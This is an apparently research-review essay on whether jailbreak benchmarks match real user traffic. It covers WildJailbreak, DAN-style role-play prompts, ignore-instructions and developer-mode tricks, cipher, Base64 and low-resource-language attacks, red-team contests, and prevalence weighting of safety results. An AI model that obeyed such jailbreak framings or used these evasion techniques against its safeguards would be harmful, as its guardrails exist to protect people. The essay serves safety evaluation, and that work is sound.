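The comparison of a request with its altered version doesn't depend on the mix of prompts in a test set. Zulu raised GPT-4's rate from 38% to 76% on these questions, and that result holds whether Zulu makes up half of the test set or a hundredth of it. Only the average over different kinds of prompt depends on the mix, so evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting each kind separately.

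### WildJailbreak

*WildTeaming at Scale* introduces WildJailbreak, a data set whose tactics come from real users. It contains about 262,000 prompts with suitable replies, including 82,728 harmful jailbreaks. The researchers built it mainly for safety training, and it worked well for that purpose in their own tests.

To make the jailbreaks, the researchers had GPT-4 write 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 categories, using five hand-picked examples per category. For each jailbreak, they drew two to seven tactics at random from the 500 most common groups of tactics in the logs. GPT-4 or Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, then rewrote the request using those tactics. Classifiers removed rewrites that had strayed from the topic or no longer seemed harmful. Finally, the researchers removed some of the prompts with overused openings, such as "Imagine" and "You are a".

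Almost every step loses information about how often users make each request or use each tactic. The requests reflect what GPT-4 produces when asked for harmful requests, which may differ considerably from what people want. The logs yielded 5,688 groups of tactics, so keeping 500 removes the rare ones, and drawing at random from the rest may not preserve how common each one was.

Drawing tactics at random also breaks up the combinations found in the logs. There, less common tactics often appeared alongside a few dominant ones, such as a fictional justification, and users presumably chose tactics to suit their requests. Someone seeking explicit fiction, for example, has a more obvious reason to set up a sexual role-play than someone seeking a stranger's address. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to draw seven tactics from 500, and the researchers had mined only 16,854 prompts. A random set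 of seven therefore almost certainly never occurred in those prompts, even though each tactic did.

The rewriting models then introduce repeated phrases. Even after the thinning, the words "you are a" occur 15,371 times in the 82,728 harmful jailbreaks. The researchers also added about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, so about 51% of the data set is harmful, roughly five times the share of WildChat messages that moderation tools flagged.

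The researchers built the test set of 2,000 harmful jailbreaks somewhat differently. They combined requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, with one to five tactics each, which gave about 12,000 candidates. They then tried these on the weakest model in each of several families and kept the attacks that succeeded against at least one. This selection makes the test harder, much as it does for Challenging Prompts. Tulu-2-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 63.6% of the final prompts, and its rate on all the candidates would presumably have been lower.

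### Why fluent text is not representative text

*WildTeaming at Scale* does offer a measure of how natural its attacks are, called *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how poorly it predicted a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The text's perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text usually has lower perplexity than gibberish. Defenders can use perplexity to block strange-looking prompts, so low perplexity also makes an attack harder to detect.

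The WildTeaming study used Vicuna-7B to calculate the perplexity of successful attacks. For attacks on Vicuna-7B itself, the average was about 4,063 for GCG's optimised strings, 13.74 for AutoDAN, 9.42 for PAIR and 8.65 for WildTeaming's composed prompts. By this measure, composed attacks are much more like ordinary writing than GCG strings are.

But perplexity is calculated for one text at a time and doesn't measure how often people send such a text. Ten thousand copies of a single well-written prompt would have a low average perplexity. AutoDAN comes close to this. Its prompts are fairly fluent, but its first few successful attacks on a request had an average similarity of 0.97, on a scale where 1 means identical. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the number of tactics in a prompt. When the researchers varied that number from one to six, perplexity stayed between about 7 and 10, so a test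 set could have far too many elaborate jailbreaks and still look natural by this measure.

Low perplexity may even be a sign that a prompt is atypical. Language models tend to assign low perplexity to the tidy sentences that other language models write, while people misspell words, drop punctuation and paste in fragments. Moshood and colleagues rejected any altered prompt whose perplexity was more than twice that of the original. A rule like this removes garbled text, but it can also remove a prompt for looking like something a person typed in a hurry.

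## What attacks ordinary users attempt

A typical user-written jailbreak gives the model a character to play. Zhao and colleagues reproduce one from WildChat that asks the model to play "Narotica", a character with no moral or ethical restrictions. The prompt tells the model to start every reply with the character's name and never to warn the user or withhold an answer.

The best-known character is DAN, short for "do anything now". Shen and colleagues grouped their 1,405 shared jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 families, most of them tiny. DAN and its close variants form the earliest and most widespread of the large families. These prompts repeatedly describe DAN as free of OpenAI's rules. One version adds a game in which the model starts with ten tokens and loses five each time it refuses. Prompts in other families tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, state that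 a "developer mode" is on, or add a second character who always contradicts the first.

Few people who post jailbreaks do so regularly. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once, and 28 kept posting for more than 100 days. The large families of jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak may therefore not have helped write it.

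Known jailbreaks are a small part of ordinary traffic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds prominent jailbreak patterns in 9,845 of WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations, just under 1%. One jailbreak, which 211 people copied from the internet, accounts for about two fifths of those. The true share of jailbreaks must be higher, because this count leaves out the ones people made up themselves.

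Some people who try to get around a filter are simply in the middle of a story. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines Reddit posts by users of companion chatbots and finds far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. Users also disliked filters that stopped a reply halfway through. This fits another result from Shen and colleagues, who mapped shared prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts for games and stories, in which the model also plays a character.

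### Counting the tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* provides the largest inventory of users' tactics. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of a tactic in the filtered log prompts, an average of 6.3 per prompt (6.9 for WildChat and 5.5 for LMSYS-Chat-1M). Samples from HH-RLHF and two other public safety-training data sets averaged 1.8 to 2.1, and attacks generated by the PAIR method averaged 4.6.

The most common themes were role-play, coded language, fictional characters, detailed characters, denial of ethical constraints, rule-breaking, and putting the request into a different kind of text, such as a film script or a table. Very specific instructions and giving the model a sexual character were also among the dominant tactics. "Coded language" includes euphemisms and made-up names for forbidden things, so its prominence does not mean that many users sent ciphers.

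The tactics appear to vary widely, since even the 20 largest of the 5,688 clusters made up only a small fraction of the total. But the number of distinct ideas is probably well below 5,688, because some clusters are hard to tell apart. For example, one is called "fictional justifications", while another contains fictional scenarios for getting round the model's policy.

The figure of 6.3 tactics per prompt may also include ordinary requests. GPT-4 was told to list every tactic in each prompt, and its starting list included asking politely and adding irrelevant instructions. The example given for irrelevant instructions is a request for an extremely long story with a lot of dialogue, which may simply be what the user wants. GPT-4 labelled every source the same way, so the gap between the logs and the training sets is more informative than the figure itself, though part of that gap may reflect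 how much detail people put into requests for fiction.

People who set out to attack a model use many of the same devices. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into families of attack. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51%. Some participants succeeded by asking directly, without using any technique.

Benchmarks often spread their attacks more evenly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes at least one attack from each of eight categories, all taken from existing work. Its classification gives a "prevalence" for each mechanism, which measures how often the mechanism appears in the evidence researchers used to build the classification, not how often users try it.

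### What people ask for

The harmful requests that moderation software can recognise in WildChat are overwhelmingly sexual. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.93% of messages as sexual, compared with 0.79% for violence, 0.70% for harassment, 0.14% for hate and 0.05% for self-harm. A message can be flagged in more than one category, and 6.05% of messages were flagged in at least one, so nearly every flagged message was flagged as sexual.

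Most of these flags are probably right. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) checked a set of real chats by hand and disagreed with the same tool on 8% of them. The tool had flagged something harmless in 4.6%, and another 3.4% were toxic only in particular contexts. Users were the main source of the toxicity, and many asked for it outright at the start of a conversation.

But none of the classifier's five categories covers fraud, hacking or making weapons, so WildChat's figures cannot show how often people asked for help with those. Heavy users may also skew the percentages. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that they dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs.

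OpenAI's own data are quite different. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Two thirds concerned illegal activity, a category that ranges from petty wrongdoing to cybercrime and biological weapons, and only 9% were erotic. The table compares these figures with those for WildChat and HarmBench. The HarmBench figures come from *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) and cover 398 of the benchmark's 400 text prompts. WildChat's percentages are shares of all messages, while the others are shares of safety-related prompts only.

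| Topic | WildChat | ChatGPT sample | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 9.4% | No category |
| Hate and harassment | 0.14% and 0.70% | 13.7% | 6% (harassment only) |
| Violence | 0.79% | No category | No category |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | No category | No category |
| Crime, including hacking and weapons | Not measured | 67.1% | 47% |
| Personal data, defamation, political influence | Not measured | 9.8% | No category |
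| Misinformation | Not measured | No category | 16% |
| Copyright | Not measured | No category | 25% |
| General harm | Not measured | No category | 6% |

WildChat's users were most often flagged for sexual text, which has no category in HarmBench. HarmBench's emphasis on crime is much closer to that of the ChatGPT sample, but that sample is weak evidence of what ChatGPT's users want. Yuan and colleagues assembled it to compare two training methods, particularly on requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, and most such requests fall under illegal activity. The sample also includes harmless questions on these subjects. Its erotic category covers only harmful sexual content, whereas WildChat's label covers sexual text in general.

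Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, but how often users' jailbreaks involve it seems to be unknown. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found no reliable estimate for a calculation that required one.

Topics and rates vary with the product and its users. *ShareChat* (2025) ran toxicity classifiers on conversations that people had shared from five chatbots. The classifiers flagged as toxic roughly 3% to 4% of the conversations with Perplexity, an AI search service, and 11% to 13% of those with Grok, xAI's chatbot. *MinorBench* (2025) examined 26,525 prompts to a teaching chatbot and another 282 from one science class. Students asked many questions about sex, and others about crimes such as pickpocketing a teacher or building a bomb. Most of the examples are undisguised questions, which a test made up only of jailbreaks would miss.

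### Whether users' attacks have a ceiling

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue that there is a limit to how sophisticated ordinary users' attacks get. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two red-teaming events at the hacking conference DEF CON. Users had written something toxic in 110,229 of these, and in 36,288 the model's reply was toxic too. For a subsample of 103,981 conversations, they calculated 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary variety, reading difficulty and how well a small language model could predict the text.

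They compared groups of conversations using *Cliff's delta*. Take one conversation at random from each group, and let X and Y be their scores on some measure:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

δ is 1 if every score in the first group is higher than every score in the second, −1 if every score is lower, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. When there are no ties, δ = 0.20 means that a randomly chosen conversation from the first group scores higher than one from the second 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues treat values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

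They compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations in pairs on each measure, making 36 comparisons. The mean delta was 0.016, equivalent to one group scoring higher than the other 50.8% of the time. Positive and negative values cancel in a mean, but the individual values were also small, with a standard deviation of 0.085 and only three outside the negligible range. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal conversations (0.20) and scored lower on variety of vocabulary (−0.18) and on a measure based on file compression (−0.16). Longer texts repeat more words, so the lower variety may be due to length.

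Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended, but they identify jailbreaks with automatic toxicity scores, which may misclassify conversations. A conversation is a successful jailbreak if the user and the model both score above 0.5, an unsuccessful one if only the user does, and normal otherwise. A polite request for a convincing phishing email would probably get a low score, so the conversation would count as normal even if the model wrote the email. Someone who swears at the model over a broken spreadsheet formula could be counted as attempting a jailbreak, as could someone who asks for something obscene without using any trick.

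Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a share a of the supposed jailbreaks are really ordinary conversations, and a share b of the supposedly normal ones are really jailbreaks. If the mislabelled conversations are otherwise typical of the group they belong in, then:

measured δ = (1 − a − b) × true δ

Human labels give some idea of how large a might be. In ToxicChat, 7.1% of prompts were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks, so at most about a quarter of the toxic prompts were jailbreaks. If a were also a quarter here and b were close to zero, the measured values would be a quarter of the true ones, and the true delta for length would be 0.80 instead of 0.20. The collections differ, so 0.80 is not an estimate, but mislabelling on this scale could easily hide a large difference.

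Shen and colleagues, who relied on users' own tags to identify jailbreaks, found that the jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as the other prompts that people shared. The jailbreaks also grew longer over 2023, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Prompts in the original DAN family averaged 426 tokens, while those in a later and more elaborate family averaged 934. People, or at least those who write jailbreaks for others, seem to have been adapting to better defences.

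Creo and colleagues found no such growth among WildChat's users, whose messages stayed about as toxic and complex over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023. Both results could be right, since the people posting new jailbreaks are a small minority. But WildChat is the only collection in the study that allows comparison over time, and the version used covers only about a year of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users of newer, stricter models may have more reason to try elaborate attacks.

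The statistical case for a ceiling on complexity is weaker than the comparison of averages. The researchers checked whether any of their measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so, and none did. That counts against one kind of extreme tail, but it doesn't show that complexity has a maximum, because the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either.

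The measures also describe the text of an attack, which can be simple even if the idea behind it is clever. For example, putting a request into the past tense hardly changes its length or vocabulary. The study supports the narrower claim that toxic conversations look much like other conversations on these 12 measures.

Even if ordinary people are limited in the attacks they can invent, they can still copy attacks from others. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might develop more sophisticated attacks for laypeople to copy. Copying on the forums was sometimes slow. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, perhaps because its creators had asked people not to spread it.

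## Whether ciphers, encodings and low-resource translation occur in real traffic

The jailbreaks that researchers have found in chat logs mostly use role-play and fiction. However, the researchers' tools had to interpret the text, so they could have missed harmful requests in Base64 or isiZulu.

The question is whether users send harmful requests as ciphers, encodings or low-resource translations, how often, and which users do. An encoding such as Base64 follows a public standard, while a cipher changes the letters by a rule meant to hide the message, such as moving each one three places along the alphabet. A translated attack puts the request in a language in which the attacker hopes the model is less likely to refuse. There seems to be no reliable published count of any of these in ordinary traffic. There is partial evidence for several groups of users, and it differs a good deal between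 them.

### The laboratory background

Researchers give disguised text a lot of attention. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) classifies published attacks on language models into 507 entries, of which 132 (about a quarter) fall under obfuscation, the largest group of techniques. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test suite for systems that supervise language models, includes Base64, Morse code, Braille and translation into low-resource languages. Such lists reflect the techniques researchers have thought of, which other people may or may not use.

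Much of this interest goes back to 2023. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) found that translating a harmful request into a low-resource language could work about as well as more elaborate jailbreaks. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) tested conversations with models in Morse code and two old letter-substitution ciphers. It also tested SelfCipher, a method in which the prompt asks the model to act as an expert in a secret code but everything stays in ordinary language.

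The best-known versions of these attacks have since weakened. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated harmful prompts into four African languages and sent them to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The test had 47 prompts, so those rates amount to about eight and six answers. Marx and Dunaiski contrast them with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the older figure may come from tests that added an explicit instruction to misbehave to the translated requests. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that common encodings had lost much of their effect on models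 of GPT-4o's generation, but unfamiliar ones often still worked.

### What searches of public logs would miss

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the obvious places to look for ordinary users' jailbreak attempts. *WildTeaming at Scale* and Creo and colleagues both searched these datasets for jailbreaks on a large scale. Neither study counts encoded or translated requests, and neither used a method likely to find many.

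An encoded request could easily fail two steps of WildTeaming's filter. A Base64 string contains no offensive words, so OpenAI's moderation tool would have to decode it to detect the harm. The tool could still flag a reply in plain English, but attackers often ask for the reply in the same code, which makes both halves of the conversation look harmless. Tulu2-7B could also hardly give a harmful reply to a prompt it could not decode. When Handa and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of similar size, it decoded none of their Base64 requests. A model that small would probably struggle with isiZulu as well.

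The researchers read about 200 of the surviving prompts and found coded wording among the tactics, but no cipher. In their example of coded wording, the user defines two terms, each standing for part of an offensive phrase, and asks the model to combine them. Other users put their requests into JSON or CSV, data formats that leave the words readable. Translation appears once, as an example of hiding a request inside another task, but that user wrote the instructions in English and asked for output in Dutch, which is not a low-resource language.

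Creo and colleagues included far more conversations but relied on toxicity scores to classify them. The scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M came from OpenAI's tool, and those for most of the rest came from Detoxify. They classified 2,114,400 of the 2,224,629 conversations as normal, and that group would almost certainly include any encoded request.

Some of the study's complexity measures could have helped to find encoded text, which is hard for a language model to predict and breaks into unusually many tokens for its length. But Creo and colleagues calculated these measures for at most 10,000 normal conversations per collection, or about 1% of WildChat, and then compared whole groups. If one conversation in 1,000 had an extreme score, Cliff's delta would move by at most 0.002, so the comparison could not have revealed such conversations. A search for individual outliers on the same measures would be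 much better suited to finding them, and it would not depend on anyone having decoded the text.

ToxicChat has similar gaps, although it has human labels. It covers only English, so it excludes requests translated into other languages. Base64 could pass the language filter because it consists of English letters, digits and symbols, but its toxicity score would probably be so low that Lin and colleagues would label it harmless without reading it.

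The true number of encoded prompts in these logs may also be small because the models of the time read encoded text poorly. WildChat's users mostly talked to GPT-3.5 and many of LMSYS-Chat-1M's to Vicuna, and in Chu and colleagues' tests, Base64 made both models less likely to give a harmful answer. Users who tried it would mostly have received nonsense or a refusal and had little reason to try again. Later models read encoded text better, so even an accurate count from 2023 would be a poor guide to what users attempt now.

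### Jailbreak forums

Most of what Shen and colleagues collected from forums is readable prose. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks from that collection and from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. For each day, they sampled JailbreakChat prompts in proportion to their net votes at the time. This reflects popularity better than counting each posted prompt once, though votes don't measure how often people used a prompt. The top prompt on 9 June 2023 was an instruction for ChatGPT to act as though it had a developer mode.

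Piet and colleagues focus on reusable jailbreaks, to which a user adds a harmful request. DAN fits this description, but Base64 transforms the request itself and leaves no separate text to collect. A forum post could still explain how to encode a request. Its readers might then send thousands of encoded prompts that look nothing like the post, and a count of forum prompts would miss them all.

The same study uses WildChat as its source of harmless queries. If WildChat contains encoded attacks that no tool has flagged, they may be among those queries, and a detector would learn to let them through. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that testing on a provider's own traffic would be more accurate but consider it infeasible because of privacy restrictions.

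### People who attack for prizes or pay

Ciphers are much easier to find among people trying to beat a particular defence. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge, held in February 2025, in which 339 people tried to make a Claude model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They held more than 300,000 chats with the model, while separate classifiers checked its inputs and outputs.

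Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings among the most successful strategies, along with role-play, replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as genuine instructions. It doesn't report how often each strategy was attempted. A rarely used strategy can still account for many of the successes. If 5% of attempts used a cipher and ciphers worked ten times as often as everything else, they would account for about 34% of the successes.

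Participants used ciphers specifically to get past the classifier that checked the model's replies, which suggests that the use of ciphers depends on the defence. Users who face only the model's refusals can try arguing or inventing a story, but a filter gives them a reason to make the text unreadable. If more chatbots acquire filters, ciphers may become more common among determined users, whatever their share was in 2023.

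The challenge also made experimenting unusually easy. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and says that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. The grader also had trouble with disguised text. It refused to grade about 10% of submissions on one question, and Anthropic found that about 1% of those would have passed if the replies had been decoded further and graded by a more permissive model.

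Competitors in HackAPrompt, an earlier competition, switched languages to get round a filter. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports on over 600,000 prompts collected from more than 2,800 people, whose usual goal was to make a model output the phrase "I have been PWNED". In one challenge, the software put a backslash before every character of the input, which made English very hard for the model to follow. Competitors switched to Chinese, where a single character can carry as much meaning as a word, and the model could follow their instructions again. The target phrase was harmless, and this was not a low-resource attack because Chinese has plenty of training text.

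Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,000 of the prompts to estimate the mix of techniques, and its labels agreed with their own about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt contained ordinary instructions. The next most common technique was manipulating the surrounding context, for example by telling the model to disregard what it had read before. The scoring penalised long prompts, which may have discouraged encodings, since Base64 makes a text about a third longer.

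Expert attackers appear to use ciphers more. Of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 used a cipher, and most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, so this proportion does not estimate how often experts use ciphers. It does show that skilled attackers have found ciphers worth developing against current defences.

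### Malicious actors

People who intend to use a harmful answer are the hardest group to study. Developers publish threat reports about accounts they have caught. These reports can show that an attacker used a cipher or a translation at least once, but not how often this happens, because the developer's own detectors selected the cases and may miss attackers whose encoding worked perfectly.

Companies that sell prompt filters also see a lot of traffic, but they benefit when customers believe that exotic attacks are common, and they define what counts as an attack through their own products. A percentage from such a company would need a published detection method and a stated denominator to settle the question. Data from prize contests can't replace either source, because contestants try to win under the contest's rules, while someone planning a crime may prefer whatever attracts the least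 notice.

### What a search that finds nothing would prove

Suppose that researchers searched a log for encoded harmful requests and found none. Let p be the true share of conversations that contain one, and let the log be a random sample of N conversations. If the detector is perfect, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

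(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With a million conversations, the rate could be as high as 3 per million.

No detector is perfect. If it finds only a share s of the cases, each conversation produces a sighting with probability p × s, and the limit rises to:

p ≈ 3/(N × s)

For a million conversations, the limit grows quickly as the detector gets worse:

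| Share of cases the detector finds | Highest rate compatible with no sightings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million |
| 20% | 15 per million |
| 2% | 150 per million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 per million |

Even at a rate of 15 per million, a service with 100 million conversations a day could receive 1,500 such requests daily. At the rate in the last row of the table, it could receive 300,000.

When a search has several steps, s is the product of their pass rates. If a moderation tool flagged 20% of encoded requests and a small model gave a harmful answer to 10% of those, s would be 0.02. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by running encoded versions of known harmful prompts through the same steps. They would need to repeat the measurement from time to time. In Piet and colleagues' data, a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% of attacks initially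 and 5.5% nine months later.

WildTeaming reports no ciphers in the 200 prompts its researchers read by hand, which by the same formula is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. If the 200 were a random sample, up to about 250 of the 16,854 filtered prompts could contain a cipher. This limit covers only prompts that passed the filter.

Conversations are also not independent, because someone who discovers that an encoding works may use it every day, while most people never try one. Counting users is therefore safer than counting conversations. WildChat has 204,736 IP addresses, so even if a perfect detector found no encoded requests, up to about 15 in every million users could be sending them. These upper limits don't apply to people outside the sample, such as attackers who avoid a service that publishes its users' conversations.

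### Speakers and translators

A harmful message in isiZulu may come from an attacker who translated it or from someone who speaks isiZulu. Deng and colleagues distinguished these cases in 2023. In their unintentional scenario, a person asks something in their own language and encounters weaker safeguards. In the intentional scenario, a malicious user combines the language with an instruction designed to break the safeguards.

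The unintentional scenario is a naturally occurring distribution shift that requires no jailbreak. Low-resource languages have little training text but may have many speakers. Kiswahili has tens of millions of speakers, yet Marx and Dunaiski report that it makes up only 0.0095% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Safety for these speakers matters even if no attacker ever uses translation.

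An automatic language identifier can estimate how many messages are in each language, and Creo and colleagues ran one on their collections. For rare languages, though, even a small error rate can produce more false labels than correct ones. If 1 message in 10,000 is in isiZulu and the identifier wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 of the others as isiZulu, about ten of every eleven messages with that label would be mistakes. Encoded text could add more errors, since an identifier that must always choose a language will assign one to Base64 as well.

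A user's other messages would be better evidence of why they used a language than a language label, even a correct one. Someone who speaks the language probably also uses it, perhaps mixed with English, to ask about homework, recipes and work. A user who writes in English except when making a harmful request is more likely to be translating. Researchers could roughly make this comparison using WildChat's hashed IP addresses, although several people can share an address, and a bilingual person may prefer one language for private subjects.

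Translated test sets resemble an attacker's translated English prompts more than the prompts that speakers of the language would write. Marx and Dunaiski translated English prompts with Google Translate, translated them back to check that the meaning had survived, and kept only those that scored well above average. This left 47 of 314 single prompts and 55 of 537 longer conversations. The selection makes it less likely that a garbled translation explains a refusal, but the remaining prompts are still English requests that happen to translate cleanly. Speakers of isiZulu may want different things and phrase their requests differently.

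The researchers also had native speakers rewrite the opening message of the longer conversations and continue them in their own way. The speakers could respond to what the model said, while the automated version sent a fixed sequence of messages. These are the average rates of harmful replies:

| Language | Automated script | Human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
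| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether a jailbreak in a low-resource language succeeds. Their automated results offer some support, since the models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in isiZulu and isiXhosa, the languages with the worst translations. But with a human attacker, the success rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve. Much of the gain in the other languages may therefore have come from people adapting to the model's replies.

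Differences between individuals were larger than most differences between languages. The success rates of the three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%. All three were deliberately pursuing a harmful goal, so their results don't show how often a model would fail isiZulu speakers who weren't trying to get around its safeguards. Measuring that would require messages that speakers wrote for their own purposes and people fluent in isiZulu to judge the replies.

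## Weighting test results by how common each kind of prompt is

Even without a reliable count of encoded or translated attacks, evaluators can work out how much such a count would change a test result. A model's overall failure rate depends on how common each type of prompt is and how often the model fails on it:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of the type) × (failure rate on the type)

The sum runs over all types of prompt, and the shares add up to 1. Using the shares found in real traffic is called *prevalence weighting*.

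Suppose that 90% of the harmful requests to a service use role-play, 9% are direct and 1% are encoded, and that evaluators know how often two safety methods fail on each type. All of these numbers are invented:

| Type of request | Real share | Method A fails | Method B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 2% | 5% |
| Direct | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| Encoded | 1% | 40% | 5% |
| Average with equal shares | | 14.3% | 4.0% |
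| Average with real shares | | 2.29% | 4.73% |

With the real shares, Method A's rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.29%. Encoded requests contribute 0.40 percentage points of that. With equal shares, the rate is 14.3% and encoded requests contribute 13.3 points, so the equal-share average mostly measures how Method A handles encoded requests.

The order of the methods depends on how common encoded requests are. Let e be their share, and keep ten role-play requests for every direct one. On role-play and direct requests together, Method A fails 1.91% of the time and Method B 4.73%, so the overall rates are:

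Method A: 1.91% × (1 − e) + 40% × e

Method B: 4.73% × (1 − e) + 5% × e

The two methods' rates are equal when e, the share of encoded requests, is about 7.5%. Method A is safer below that point and Method B above it, so an operator only needs to know which side of 7.5% the share falls on. If the operator can't tell, Method B has the advantage of being predictable, because its rate hardly changes with e. Method A's rate rises by almost 0.4 points for every extra percentage point of encoded requests, and that share may grow if attackers learn that encoding works.

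These rates are failures per harmful request. To convert them to failures per request across all traffic, evaluators can add harmless requests as a fourth type. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, and harmless requests never get a harmful reply, Method A fails 22.9 times per 100,000 requests and Method B 47.3 times. Both rates are 100 times smaller than before, so Method A still fails less often.

### Every average has weights

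A plain benchmark average uses the same formula, but its weights are the shares of each kind of prompt that the benchmark's builders chose. Copyright prompts therefore get a quarter of the weight in a HarmBench average.

On tests of general ability, the ranking of models can vary between types of question. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranks models separately on each subject and finds that the median model's best and worst ranks are five places apart. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) ranks models by how often they win comparisons. None of the eight Claude models is in its overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing and analysis. Neither work covers safety, where rankings could vary more or less.

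When comparing two methods, evaluators can check whether the weights affect the ranking before debating what the weights should be. If one method fails less often on every type of prompt, it has the lower average failure rate however common each type is. The ranking can change only if each method does better on at least one type, which evaluators can tell from the failure rates for each type but not from a published average.

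### Reweighting an existing test set

Evaluators who already have results from a constructed test set can adjust them to match traffic. This is *importance weighting*. Each result gets a weight that depends on the type t of its prompt:

w(t) = (share of t in traffic) / (share of t in the test set)

With J = 1 for a failure and J = 0 otherwise, the adjusted failure rate over n prompts is:

(1/n) × Σ w(t) × J

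Suppose the invented test set contains 100 prompts of each type. Role-play prompts get a weight of 0.90 / 0.333 = 2.7, direct prompts 0.27 and encoded prompts 0.03. Method A fails on 2 role-play prompts, 1 direct prompt and 40 encoded prompts, so its weighted failure rate is (2 × 2.7 + 1 × 0.27 + 40 × 0.03) / 300 = 2.29%, the same as before.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones, weights apps this way. It divides each app's share of recent use by its share of the data used to set the safeguard's threshold. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies the idea to language model tests and calls the results deployment-weighted scores.

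*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this method in a discussion of automatic judges. Every kind of input in the target traffic must also appear in the test data, and the outcome for each kind must be the same in both. For a safety test, the second condition means, for example, that a model must fail as often on the test's role-play prompts as on users' role-play prompts.

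OpenAI's Challenging Prompts don't meet that condition, because the hate prompts in the set are probably harder than those in ordinary traffic. Adjusting the share of hate prompts would not make them any easier.

Even without such selection, a type can be too broad. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to break any safeguards. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the open model Phi-4 had roughly a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Both versions are direct requests in plain English, so a single failure rate for "direct requests" depends heavily on which wordings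 the evaluators include.

### Where reweighting breaks down

The most common obstacle is that nobody knows the real share of each kind of prompt, since even developers with access to the logs have to sort prompts with imperfect classifiers. Evaluators can try a range of shares and report where the ranking of methods changes. For example, if they report that Method A is better unless encoded requests exceed 7.5% of prompts, readers can apply that result to a service the evaluators know nothing about.

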